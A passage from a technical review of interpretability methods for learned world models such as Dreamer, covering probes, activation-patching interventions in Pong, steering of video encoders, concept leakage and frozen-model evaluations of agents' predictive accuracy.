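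A planner can choose the worse plan even when a linear probe recovers the relevant concept perfectly. Suppose a scene has only two properties, the block's position p and the brightness b of a lamp that doesn't matter to the task. One model encodes the scene as (p, 0.1b) and another as (0.1p, b). A linear probe recovers p perfectly from both. The planner chooses the plan whose encoded outcome is closest to the encoded goal. Plan A leaves the block 1 cm from the goal with the brightness off by 5, and plan B leaves the block 4 cm away with the right brightness. In the first model, the distances to the goal are 1.1 for plan A and 4 for plan B, so the planner chooses A. In the second, they are 5.0 and 0.4, so it chooses B, which leaves the block farther from the goal. The probe's learned weights can correct for how each property is scaled, but the planner's distance uses the encoded values as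 they are.

The "rank agreement" column directly measures how well the model ranks outcomes. Wang and colleagues took 64 random action sequences for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, and compared the model's ranking of the outcomes with the true one. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The extra losses improved agreement, but the three versions trained with them score about the same, while their success rates differ by 29 points. Rank agreement therefore explains only part of the gap in success rates.

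The size of the gap also depends on the amount of training. These models had one pass through the data. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7 per cent, only 2.7 points above the published figure for plain LeWM. Each version had a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Accurate probes do not guarantee good planning. In TwoRoom, where an agent has to walk through a door, linear probes for the agent's position reached a correlation of 0.996 on LeWM and on PLDM, a similar model, but only 0.824 on DINO-WM. Yet DINO-WM had the highest success rate listed by Wang and colleagues, at 100 per cent, compared with 87 for LeWM and 97 for PLDM. On CartPole, LeWM's position error was about 1 per cent when it learned from images, but its planner scored only 151, compared with 757 when the model learned from true states. Adding true velocities removed most of the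 velocity error but raised the score only to 178.

Dreamer would probably avoid the failure in the lamp example because its actor doesn't measure distances. The actor is a trained network that can rescale its inputs, as a probe can. But in any world model, even an accurate probe can't reveal errors in the transition. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a perfect simulator's transitions but left its states fully readable, the probes' R² stayed at 1 while the planner's reward fell.

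### Probing a concept that the model was trained on

In CBWM and a fully supervised NeSy-WM, the training loss includes an error for each concept. A probe that later finds the same concept in the same kind of data mostly confirms that training worked. That check is useful because training can fail or overfit, but it isn't independent evidence that the world model needed the concept to make its predictions. The concept loss trains the state to encode the concept whether or not prediction requires it.

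Supervising a concept can improve behaviour on some tasks and worsen it on others. Zeng and colleagues trained LeWM to output the true physical state from its encodings and from its predictions. The success rate rose from 69.7 to 80.7 per cent on Cube and from 83.2 to 96.3 per cent on a two-room task. It fell from 82.3 to 67.2 per cent on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target, and changed little on Push-T.

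A tester can learn more by probing for things that training did not supervise. If the labels covered only positions, the tester can probe for velocities. If the labels applied only to states inferred from real frames, the tester can probe imagined states. Scenes that break a correlation in the training data are also useful. In a model with a residual channel, it also helps to probe that channel for the named concepts, which would detect the rotated copy of the mug's embedding that CBWM's orthogonality loss misses.

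Even the best of these results shows only that the information is available. Testing whether the model's predictions depend on it requires an intervention such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

### When a probe fails

A probe's failure to find a concept does not prove that the concept is missing from the state. The concept may be encoded in a form the probe can't decode, spread over several time steps, or too rare in the training episodes. The labels may also be wrong.

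If a probe that fails on the latent states also fails on raw frames or on the true state, the fault lies in the probe or the data. If it succeeds on those but fails on the latent states at every probe size and window length, the model has probably lost the concept. Dreamer's decoder provides another check because it takes the same h and z as input. If the decoded image consistently shows the ball in the right place on new frames, the state must contain the ball's position, whatever the probe's score.

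A missing concept isn't always a defect. STARWM's states contain little information about the shape's random position in NoisyShape, yet it predicted the other properties nearly perfectly. The omission matters if the concept affects the reward or later states, as velocity does in Pong, or if an overseer was relying on seeing it.

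## Testing whether a concept drives the predictions

To test whether a prediction depends on a concept, a tester has to change the concept inside the model and check whether the prediction changes in the right way.

### Moving the ball in Pong

Pong suits this test because the tester can move the ball in both the real game and the model. Suppose the ball is heading for the agent's side, 80 pixels from the top of the screen and dropping 2 pixels per step. In ten steps it will reach the right edge 100 pixels from the top, where the agent's paddle is. The tester wants to know whether the model would predict a lost point if the ball were at 120 instead.

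1. Record an episode, and save the console's memory, the actions and the random seed along with the frames.
2. At the chosen step, copy the game and change the ball's height in the copy from 80 to 120. Run the copy for 15 steps with the recorded actions and the same seed.
3. Run the world model on the original frames up to the chosen step, then overwrite its ball height with 120.
4. Roll the model forward for 15 steps with the recorded actions, without new frames and without repeating the edit.
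5. At every step, compare the predicted image, reward and other concepts with the copied game.

In the copy, the ball reaches the edge at 140, misses the paddle by 40 pixels and costs the agent a point. The table shows two ways the model might respond (the model's numbers are invented):

| | Ball height at the edit | One step later | Ten steps later | Chance of losing the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
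| Original game | 80 | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| Copied game | 120 | 122 | 140 | 1 |
| Model, if the edit lasts | 120 | 122 | 139 | 0.7 |
| Model, if the transition undoes the edit | 120 | 82 | 100 | 0.1 |

Some of the other concepts should change too. The opponent's paddle should not jump at the moment of the edit, but a few steps later it should be lower than in the original game, because it follows the ball. The agent's paddle should move exactly as it did in the original game, because the actions are the same.

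If the edit fails, the model may not use the concept, or it may be unable to predict this situation. To tell these apart, the tester also shows the model frames from the altered game and lets it predict from there. The tester should shift the ball's whole recent path, not just its position in one frame, because h retains information about where the ball was, and a ball that jumps 40 pixels in one step looks extremely fast.

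### The recovery rate

The run on altered frames also gives a scale for measuring the edit. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, use the recovery rate to score activation patching:

```
recovery  =  (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

Each term is the same measurement from a different run of the model. The clean run contains the value the tester wants to insert, the corrupted run lacks it, and the patched run is the corrupted run with that value copied in. In the Pong example, the clean run uses the altered frames and the corrupted run uses the original ones. If the model's probability of losing the point is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run, the recovery rate is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, which means the edit produced three quarters of the change produced by showing the model the moved ball.

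The rate is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same result. If they give 0.12 and 0.10, a random fluctuation of 0.01 in the patched run shifts the rate by 0.5. Because Dreamer samples z, the tester should use the same random numbers in each run and average over many events.

Challagundla and colleagues limit the rate to values between 0 and 1, which hides some failures. If the edit lowered the probability to 0.02, the formula would give −0.1, but the limited rate would be 0. Reporting the raw value seems better. A high rate also doesn't mean that the prediction is correct, because the clean run is also a prediction. The comparison with the copied game is therefore still necessary.

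### What a random push can do

A large enough change to almost any part of a network will change its output. The tester therefore repeats the edit with random vectors of the same length. If moving the ball raises the probability of a lost point by 0.6 and twenty random edits raise it by at most 0.05, the effect is specific to the ball's direction. If the random edits raise it by 0.4, the original edit may simply have damaged the state.

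Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows why this control matters. The study trained linear probes on IRIS, a transformer-based world model, and then pushed its internal state along the probes' directions in the game Breakout. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but random pushes would probably show a similar trend, and Zhang reports no comparison with them. The correlations were equally high for the ball's height and the paddle, even though the probe for the ball's height explained only about 58 per cent of the variance at its best layer and the paddle's probe explained over 99 per cent. The study also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

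One of Zhang's figures is more informative. Pushes along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes of the same length along the ball's directions, which serve as an unintended control.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a much stricter test, close to the Pong procedure. Their recurrent model has a state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. It receives noisy positions and velocities instead of images. Each edit is meant to change one disc's velocity, and a simulator supplies the true result.

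To build the edits, they took 1,024 pairs of runs with and without such a change and computed the difference in the model's state for each pair. They then found the few directions that best captured these differences. A linear formula calculated how far to move the model's state along each direction, given the true state and the requested change. They edited the state once and then let the model run for 12 steps. Four was the smallest number of directions that worked among those they tested.

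On three newly trained models, 71 to 100 per cent of the edits met all the criteria, depending on the model and whether the discs collided. Two of the three models passed the 80 per cent threshold both with and without collisions. Random edits of the same length passed on none of the models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time did not reproduce the effect either. The wrong-disc control is especially useful because it changes the state in a realistic way, whereas a random edit may do little simply because the model is insensitive to most directions.

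The method failed these controls when Liu and Chen shifted a disc's position instead of its velocity, so shifting the position of Pong's ball may also fail. However, their models had trained on examples with altered velocities, which may have made velocity edits easier.

### Edits that create impossible states

An edit can also produce a state that never occurs in normal operation. Setting the ball's height to 300 would put it below the bottom of the screen. Less obviously, z may encode a height of 120 while h still encodes 80. If the reward prediction is wrong in such a state, we learn little about how the model predicts real games.

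Copying the activation from a real run with the ball at 120 is safer than adding a long vector, although the copied part can still conflict with the rest of the state. If an edit adds a vector, its length should be typical of the differences between real states. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) caps the length of its learned edits at the 90th percentile of the corrections in the training data.

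Sometimes the training data contain no example of the change the tester wants. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli tried to move objects in LeWM's encodings of Push-T, a block-pushing task. Selectivity was measured as the change in the intended concept divided by the change in the others. Two of three methods could move the arm, and one reached a selectivity of 5.5 in one direction. None could move the block without moving the arm nearly as much. In the training data, the block moves only when the arm pushes it, and the blogger believes this is why the model never learned to separate the two. This is plausible, but the tests used only ten frames and covered only the encoder, with no rollout. Retraining on frames that place the arm and the block independently would be a good check.

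In the same tests, a linear probe already explained 73 per cent of the variance in the block's horizontal position after the first of the encoder's 12 layers. But edits were about as unselective as random ones through the ninth layer and became much more selective at the tenth. A tester who chose where to edit by probe score alone could therefore pick a layer where edits don't work.

A tester can also vary the action that follows the edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes this test for language models trained to track a changing state. The researchers altered the internal representation of one state and then varied the next operation. The models applied each operation to the altered state, which would be hard to explain if the edit had only made one answer more likely. In Pong, the tester could edit the model's representation of the agent's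 paddle height and then try "up" and "down". If the model uses the edited height, it should predict that the paddle moves up or down from there.

### Steering video models

Some of the best-known interventions are on large video encoders such as VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, which turn a video into internal representations. The studies below measure the effects on those representations rather than on a predicted future, so the choice of measurement method is critical.

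Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear probe to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes behind a screen. At VideoMAE's fifth layer, the probe was right 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Alam then added the probe's weight vector, scaled to a strength of 5, to the representation at that layer. This raised the probe's probability of "impossible" to 1.0 for the test videos, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.0.

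This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The probe computes

```
P(impossible)  =  sigmoid( w · f + b )

after adding α · w/‖w‖ to f:    sigmoid( w · f + b + α‖w‖ )
```

where f is the average representation and w the probe's weights. If w has length 2 and the probability starts at 0.6, an edit of strength 5 raises it above 0.9999. The same would happen with a probe for a concept that the network never uses.

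Alam measured the effect of the edits at the fifth layer, so edits at later layers couldn't have changed the result. Their lack of effect therefore doesn't support Alam's inference that the model represents physics in the early layers. Edits at earlier layers did change the probe's output, so the effect of the vector passed through part of the network. But Alam reports no edits with random vectors and no generated frames, so the experiment doesn't show that VideoMAE uses the direction to judge physics. A better test would edit the fifth layer and measure the effect on the video decoder's output.

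Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, tried to change a ball's direction of motion in V-JEPA 2's representation. Editing along a single probe's direction wasn't enough even to change what a probe could decode, with an average error of more than 80 degrees compared with 90 for random guessing. When they edited along all the probe directions they had found at the eighth layer, the error fell below half a degree. Motion direction was spread over roughly 40 to 50 dimensions in the middle of the network. A model may therefore use a concept even if an edit along one direction fails.

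This experiment also used probes both to make the edit and to measure it. Another experiment by Joseph and colleagues avoids this problem by disabling a mechanism and comparing the effects on several tasks. They stopped certain attention layers from combining information between neighbouring parts of the video. A probe's R² for motion direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at spotting impossible videos fell from 78.3 to 61.7 per cent. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent, so the intervention had not simply broken the network.

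*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports the largest effect relative to a random control. The researchers used 400 artificial clips with eight directions of motion, identified the part of the representation that encodes direction, and removed it at the seventh layer. This had 43 times as large an effect as removing random directions. The ratio was 5.3 on real videos and 54 on a larger version of the model. The researchers also used four matched controls. These matter because the removed part covers 57 per cent of the dimensions, and deleting that much of any representation would do damage, so a fair random deletion has to be equally large.

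A ratio of 43 is strong evidence that this part of the representation matters more than a random part. It doesn't give the size of the effect, since 0.43 against 0.01 and 0.043 against 0.001 have the same ratio. It also doesn't show that replacing "left" with "right" would make the model predict a ball moving right. Testing that replacement is more relevant for an overseer who wants to ask "what if" questions.

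Compact control may be easier in other kinds of model. *Physics Steering* (Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used concept directions to steer a model of physical systems, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that the training data and objective determine whether such compact variables exist. These results may not hold for Dreamer and would need to be tested there.

### What happens inside Dreamer

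Few published interventions have been made on Dreamer itself. The most relevant are by Yao and colleagues, who edited DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND, a world model that generates images by gradually removing noise. They used the survival game Crafter, the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the platform game CoinRun.

Each model first received real frames (64 for DreamerV3), then predicted four steps by itself. Yao and colleagues made one edit at the next step, then let the model run freely for eight more. The edited and unedited runs used the same actions and random noise. For DreamerV3, the edit changed the prior's probabilities for z and left h unchanged.

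Their reference edit copies in the activation that the model computes from the real frame. It serves as a benchmark, since a person correcting a model wouldn't have that activation. They compared it with ten methods that have to work out the edit from training data. One of these inverts a linear probe, changing the activation so that the probe's output moves towards the correct value. The table gives DreamerV3's gains over the unedited run in percentage points, on a quality scale of 0 to 100 that differs between the tasks:

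| Task | Reference edit, at once | Reference edit, next 8 steps | Inverted probe, at once | Inverted probe, next 8 steps | Best learned edit, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | +2.71 | +1.24 | +0.28 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| Cartpole | +0.52 | +0.92 | −0.16 | −0.03 | +3.22 |
| CoinRun | +1.06 | +1.20 | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.38 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all three tasks, so DreamerV3's transition doesn't automatically undo a correction to z. Inverting a probe gave almost no improvement, although it would be the obvious method to try after finding a decodable concept. Many of the learned edits' gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was Cartpole, where a method trained to improve the edited image beat the reference edit.

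To find out what makes the effect last, Yao and colleagues restored parts of the state to their unedited values and measured how much of the gain disappeared. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried the effect. This fits the RSSM's equations, in which the edited z feeds into the next h. An edit to a concept layer that feeds only the heads would not reach h.

The reference edit's benefit shrank over longer horizons in five of the nine combinations of model and task. In an example from STORM on CoinRun, the edit raised terrain accuracy from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent, a gain of 24 points. Eight steps later the gain was 9 points, with the edited run at 70.0 per cent and the unedited run at 61.3. Testing only the edited frame would not have shown this decline. To reduce it, Yao and colleagues trained an edit on its effects over the next four steps instead of on the current image. This helped in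 some cases, most clearly with DIAMOND on Cartpole.

An edit can also change which part of the state matters. *Compact but Moving* (2026) follows up on Liu and Chen's four directions and finds that the edit shifts the directions that most affect the model's future. Four numbers were enough to start a new trajectory in that model, but they are not a small state that one could keep tracking afterward.

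Yao and colleagues replaced all of DreamerV3's probabilities for z at once, so their reference edit doesn't show whether any particular concept drives the predictions. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* concerns the agent's behaviour more than its predictions. It found small subnetworks, with as little as 0.16 per cent of the parameters, that preserved full task performance. Editing these changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average. The sparse autoencoder that Saldyt and Zand added to a DreamerV3 model could supply more specific targets for editing, since it concentrates information about materials such as wood in single variables. So far, no study appears to have moved one named object in Dreamer's latent state and compared the whole rollout with that of a simulator reset to match.

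### What WorldModelLens provides

Part of the reason may be that most software for such experiments is built for language models, not for models with actions and imagined rollouts. In June 2026, Challagundla and colleagues released WorldModelLens, an open-source library meant to fill this gap. To connect a model, a programmer writes four functions, which encode an observation, compute the next state, supply the initial state and sample z. The decoder, reward head, continue head, actor and critic are optional.

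The library can then record any activation under its name and time step, or overwrite it during a run. For patching, it records the clean run, replaces one activation in the corrupted run and returns the effect. It can also perform the main operations in the Pong procedure, which are replaying a recorded trajectory with edits and rolling the model forward without observations. The tester still has to copy the game and change the ball's position in its memory.

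Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated the library on I-JEPA, a model that predicts the representation of hidden parts of a still image. I-JEPA has no actions, rewards or decoder, so it can't be used to test whether an edited ball produces the right reward ten steps later. The published results compare attention weights with a gradient-based method for ranking image patches by their importance to a prediction, but include no patching results. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of four layers the agreement was indistinguishable from zero.

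The library includes an adapter for DreamerV3, but tests on Dreamer at full scale were still in progress, and some adapters rebuild a model's design instead of loading the published weights. Anyone using the library on Dreamer should first confirm that the adapter reproduces the original model's predictions. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since connecting the library to I-JEPA without recording anything increased the time per step by 12 per cent, from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, though recording every activation took 6.7 times as long as running the model alone.

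### How leakage makes edits misleading

Even a perfectly placed concept layer can fail an intervention test because of leakage. Suppose a Pong model has the yes-or-no concept "ball in the upper half" and passes its probability to the reward head. The label loss for a "yes" is 0.03 at a probability of 0.97 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training does little to favor one over the other. The model could output 0.97 when the ball is rising and 0.99 when it is falling, and a reward head trained at the same time could learn to use the difference. A person would see a confident "yes" in both cases. A probability with two decimal places can take 50 values from 0.51 to 1.00, enough to carry up to 5.6 bits of hidden information.

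Overwriting the probability with 1 erases the information about the ball's movement, so the reward prediction may get worse even though the new concept value is correct. This could explain why predictions became slightly worse when Koh and colleagues put true values into a jointly trained model.

An embedding can hold even more hidden information, as the mug's position in the CBWM example showed. With a residual channel, the reward head can predict reward without using the concept variable, and then overwriting the concept does not change the predicted reward.

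Most of the evidence for this comes from classifiers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concepts encode information beyond their labels and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. Margeloiu found that learned concepts did not correspond to meaningful parts of the input, which suggests the same weakness.

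Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attributed leakage to concept sets that are too small for the task or concept predictors that are too simple to represent how concepts depend on one another. They added a side channel for information missing from the concepts and let the prediction of each concept depend on the others. Their models were nearly as accurate as leaky ones, with more accurate concepts and more effective corrections. However, the side channel is a residual channel, so it removes one reason for leakage but also lets the final predictor bypass the concepts.

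In their 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a larger concept set or a more complex final predictor can recover lost accuracy but makes the model harder to understand. They also note that the order of training affects how fully the concepts contain the information the predictor uses. A reward head trained only on true concept values cannot learn a hidden code, but it also doesn't learn to handle the concept predictor's mistakes.

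### Tests for leakage in a world model

To find out whether the reward head uses the residual channel, a tester can replace the residual with one from a randomly chosen frame and leave the concepts alone. Replacing it with zeros would be simpler but might create a state unlike any in training. The tester then does the reverse, keeping the residual and replacing the concepts. These invented reward errors show what to look for:

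| Concepts | Residual | Error if the head uses concepts | Error if the head uses the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Original | From another frame | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| From another frame | Original | 0.38 | 0.03 |

If both replacements raise the error, the head combines the two sources. The test has to measure frames with nonzero rewards separately, because most Pong frames have a reward of 0 and an average over all frames could hide a large effect on lost points. The decoder will nearly always need the residual, so a large decoder error when the residual is replaced is a concern only if the decoder also uses the residual to draw the named objects.

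To test for information in the exact probabilities, the tester can harden the concepts by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, then measure the prediction error again. An increase in error suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a probability of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about a partly hidden object. To separate the two, the tester can take only confident frames, say those with a probability above 0.95, and swap the exact values between frames with the same true concepts. Uncertainty plays almost no role in these frames, so if the error still rises, the exact values carry information other than uncertainty.

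When concepts are inputs to the transition, their values must be rounded at every step of the rollout. In the five-cell corridor, a model might store a position of 3.1 when the ball moves right and 2.9 when it moves left. It would then predict the next cell perfectly from what looks like position alone. Rounding both values to 3 removes the information about direction, so the average uncertainty returns to 0.75 bits per step, which shows that direction is missing from the concepts.

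When concepts are embeddings, a tester can swap one concept's vector between two frames. If two Pong frames have the same ball position and velocity but different heights for the agent's paddle, swapping the ball's vectors should not change the predictions. If the paddle moves in the decoded image, the ball's vector contains information about the paddle. In CBWM, the same swap between two kitchens would show whether the vector for "mug" also stores the mug's position.

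A model can pass all these tests on real frames and still leak during imagination. Predictions become less certain as a rollout continues, so more probabilities fall between 0 and 1, which probably leaves more room for hidden information. The tests therefore need to include imagined states too, and the original and altered rollouts must again use the same actions and random numbers.

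## Measuring lost predictive accuracy and finding its cause

A concept layer can hold the right values and respond correctly to edits and still make the model's predictions worse. To find out how much accuracy a design loses, we have to measure the predictions directly. Most papers report the agent's score instead, but an agent can score well with a poor world model.

### How an agent can play well with a poor world model

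Suppose a Pong model wrongly predicts that the ball always bounces back when the agent's paddle is at the top of the screen. A policy trained on these predictions learns to wait at the top, where it loses points in the real game. The agent stores the frames from the real game, the model trains on them, and the error disappears. Many other errors can remain, as long as they don't affect what the policy currently does.

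Dreamer's imagined rollouts are also short, at about 15 steps, so errors have little time to build up. An agent may also keep to situations where its model is accurate. MuZero, for example, chooses actions by searching through a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that this model evaluated unseen policies poorly, but that the search favoured actions for which the model was more accurate.

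Other parts of the agent can make up for a bad transition too. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy heads from TD-MPC2 and planned with its frozen transition alone. This planner did as well as the complete agent where the transition was accurate, but its reward dropped sharply where the transition was nearly useless, as in the Pendulum and CartPole models trained on images. They also examined a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks and found a rank correlation of −0.11 between reward and rollout accuracy across tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

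### Five Pong agents and their frozen models

The most direct evidence comes from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), in which Lu, Xia and colleagues reproduced five agents on the Atari100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of real play per game. Earlier sections covered three of them, DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND. The fourth, TWISTER, resembles STORM but adds a loss that trains it to distinguish the futures that follow from different actions. The fifth, Simulus, turns each image into a list of discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens.

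They then ran a frozen-model evaluation. They fixed each finished world model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it with the agent's usual procedure, and had that policy play 20 episodes of the real game:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
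| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

STORM's new policy scored −21.0, losing every point in all 20 episodes. DreamerV3's drop looks smaller only because its original policy was already losing, so its score could fall by at most 15.5 points.

To find the models' errors, Lu and colleagues took a policy trained on the real game without a world model and ran it inside each frozen model for 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the agent's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. The ball bounced incorrectly off a paddle in TWISTER's model and turned around without hitting anything in Simulus's. The paddle didn't follow the policy's commands in STORM's. These are selected examples, and the same failures occurred in several models. Rollouts from the agents' own policies looked consistent, so watching an agent play inside its own model is not a sufficient check.

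The gap also appears in games other than Pong. Across the benchmark's 26 games, the new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. In Boxing, DreamerV3's score fell from 82.7 with the original policy to −0.7 with the new one. There are no such results for DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game.

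All these results come from one training run per agent and one per new policy, so the published spreads measure variation between episodes, not between training runs. A gap of about 30 points in four different architectures is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between TWISTER's −13.3 and Simulus's −11.6 could easily be due to chance.

A low score can also mean that policy training failed, regardless of the model's accuracy. STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 of the 26 games, and random play scores above 0 in 12 of those. The policies had probably converged on some useless action. If so, their scores don't indicate how inaccurate the model was. One control would be to train a policy in a perfect copy of the game, with the same procedure and number of updates. Tamassia and colleagues included a control like this for planning, where planning with the perfect simulator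 succeeded only slightly more often than with the learned model. Lu and colleagues report no such control for their policies.

### Why does the gap exist?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly produces extra practice material close to what the policy is doing at the time, while new real data keep correcting it. Such a model could help the policy improve without being a reliable simulator. They tested this by stopping the model's updates at different points while the policy went on playing and training, up to 1.5 times the usual budget. These are the final scores in the real game:

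| When the model's updates stopped | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At half the budget | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At three quarters | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At the full budget | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 fits the explanation well, DIAMOND and TWISTER fit it partly, and Simulus doesn't fit it at all. If constant correction explained the whole gap, freezing earlier should also do more harm, but only STORM shows that pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains part of the gap.

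STORM's score in the last row contrasts with the first experiment. After the full training budget, its frozen model could keep a skilled policy's score at 20.0, but a new policy trained inside such a model lost every point. A likely reason is that the model is accurate for skilled play, which fills its recent data, and inaccurate for a beginner's play.

### What to measure

Four measurements show lost predictive accuracy much better than the agent's score does. For the first three, the tester rolls the model forward with the actions from a recorded episode and compares its predictions with what happened.

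**Error per concept at each horizon.** The tester compares each concept's predicted value with its true value after, for example, 1, 5 and 15 steps. Mao and colleagues define prediction error this way, as the mean squared difference between the predicted and true physical state a given number of steps ahead. A plain Dreamer model has no "ball height" variable to read, so a fair comparison measures every model the same way, such as with a detector that finds the ball in the decoded images. Breaking the error down by situation also helps. On CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the largest errors at high speeds, and an average over mostly slow frames would understate them.

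When there are no labels, a useful substitute is latent rollout consistency, the R² between the latent state the model predicts and the one it infers from the real frames at the same step. On CartPole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2 per cent after ten steps when given the true state, but only 63.8 per cent when given images. A high score can be misleading, because a collapsed model's latent states are easy to predict.

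**Image error by region.** The tester computes the error separately for the ball, the paddles, the score and the background, because similarity over the whole image is a poor guide to whether a model is useful. Fu, Feng and colleagues (*Back to Parsimonious Latents*, 2026) trained a world model partly on a robot's measured joint positions. Without that part of the training, the predicted images were about as similar to the real ones as before, but the robot succeeded less often.

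Mean squared error can hide poor reward predictions when rewards are rare. If one step in 50 brings a reward of 1 or −1, a model that always predicts 0 has an error of only 0.02. It is more informative to count the rewards the model fails to predict and the ones it predicts that don't occur. The test should also include actions other than the recorded ones, using a simulator to determine the true outcomes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a good fit to rewards did not show whether a model responded correctly to interventions.

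The **return of a policy trained in the frozen model** covers whatever the other measurements miss, but it depends on the policy's training as well as on the model. Measuring it therefore requires several training runs and the perfect-copy control.

More accurate predictions don't always lead to a higher return. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a LeWorldModel reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, those with better one-step accuracy succeeded more often at short distances, but the least accurate version succeeded most often at long ones. The paper attributes this to the planner's objective rather than the predictions, so a low return doesn't prove that the predictions are bad.

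### How small errors compound

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a rollout of 15 steps contains no error is p¹⁵:

```
p = 0.99     0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86
p = 0.98     0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74
p = 0.95     0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46
```

A concept layer that lowers one-step accuracy from 99 to 98 per cent nearly doubles the share of faulty rollouts, from 14 to 26 per cent. Over the 512 steps that Lu and colleagues inspected, even a model with 99 per cent one-step accuracy would have less than a 1 per cent chance of making no errors.

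Real errors are seldom independent. If a model predicts nine 15-step rollouts in ten perfectly and gets half the steps wrong in the tenth, its accuracy per step is 95 per cent, but about 90 per cent of its rollouts contain no error, rather than the 46 per cent expected if errors were independent. Dependence can also make errors in continuous quantities grow faster. If the predicted ball position gains a new random error of 0.2 pixels at every step, the typical error after 15 steps is 0.2 × √15 ≈ 0.8 pixels. If the model instead has the ball's speed wrong by a constant 0.2 pixels per step, the error is 3 pixels. The tester therefore can't calculate the error at 15 steps from the error at one step and has to measure it.

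How the error grows also indicates its source. If adding a concept layer raises the error by the same amount at every horizon, the source is probably the heads. If the extra error grows with the horizon, the source is probably the transition, where errors can do the most harm according to the simulation lemma.

### Isolating the cost of the concepts

A concept layer changes several things at once. It narrows the path from the latent state to the heads, adds new losses, and supplies labels that a plain model never receives. Comparing the finished model with plain DreamerV3 gives only the sum of these effects. To separate them, a builder can train four models that differ by one change each:

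1. The plain model.
2. The same model with the concept layer and residual channel added, but no labels.
3. The same again, with labels and the concept loss.
4. The labelled model without its residual channel, trained afresh.

All four should learn from the same recorded data with the same number of updates, because the data can matter more than the design. When Lu and colleagues trained Simulus's world model on frames recorded by DIAMOND, policies trained inside it scored −16.8, compared with 1.0 when the frames were recorded by STORM. It also helps to start all shared parts of the networks from identical weights, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) did when comparing two reward heads.

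The numbers below are invented. They describe a Pong model whose transition runs on the concept layer, and each is an average over three training runs. The last row adds a fifth model, which predicts the concepts on a side branch that feeds nothing else:

| Model | Ball error after 1 step (pixels) | Ball error after 15 steps (pixels) | Lost points it fails to predict | Return from the frozen model |
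|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 4.0 | 12% | 6 |
| Layer without labels | 1.0 | 5.0 | 16% | 3 |
| Labels added | 0.9 | 4.4 | 13% | 5 |
| Residual removed | 1.3 | 9.0 | 30% | −8 |
| Plain, labels on a side branch | 0.7 | 3.5 | 11% | 8 |

Narrowing the path raises the prediction error at 15 steps by 1.0 pixel, and adding the labels lowers it by 0.6. Removing the residual channel then raises it by 4.6 pixels, so the concepts lack something that the transition needs. The removal raises the error after one step by only 0.4 pixels, so the missing information matters mainly over many steps, as the ball's velocity would.

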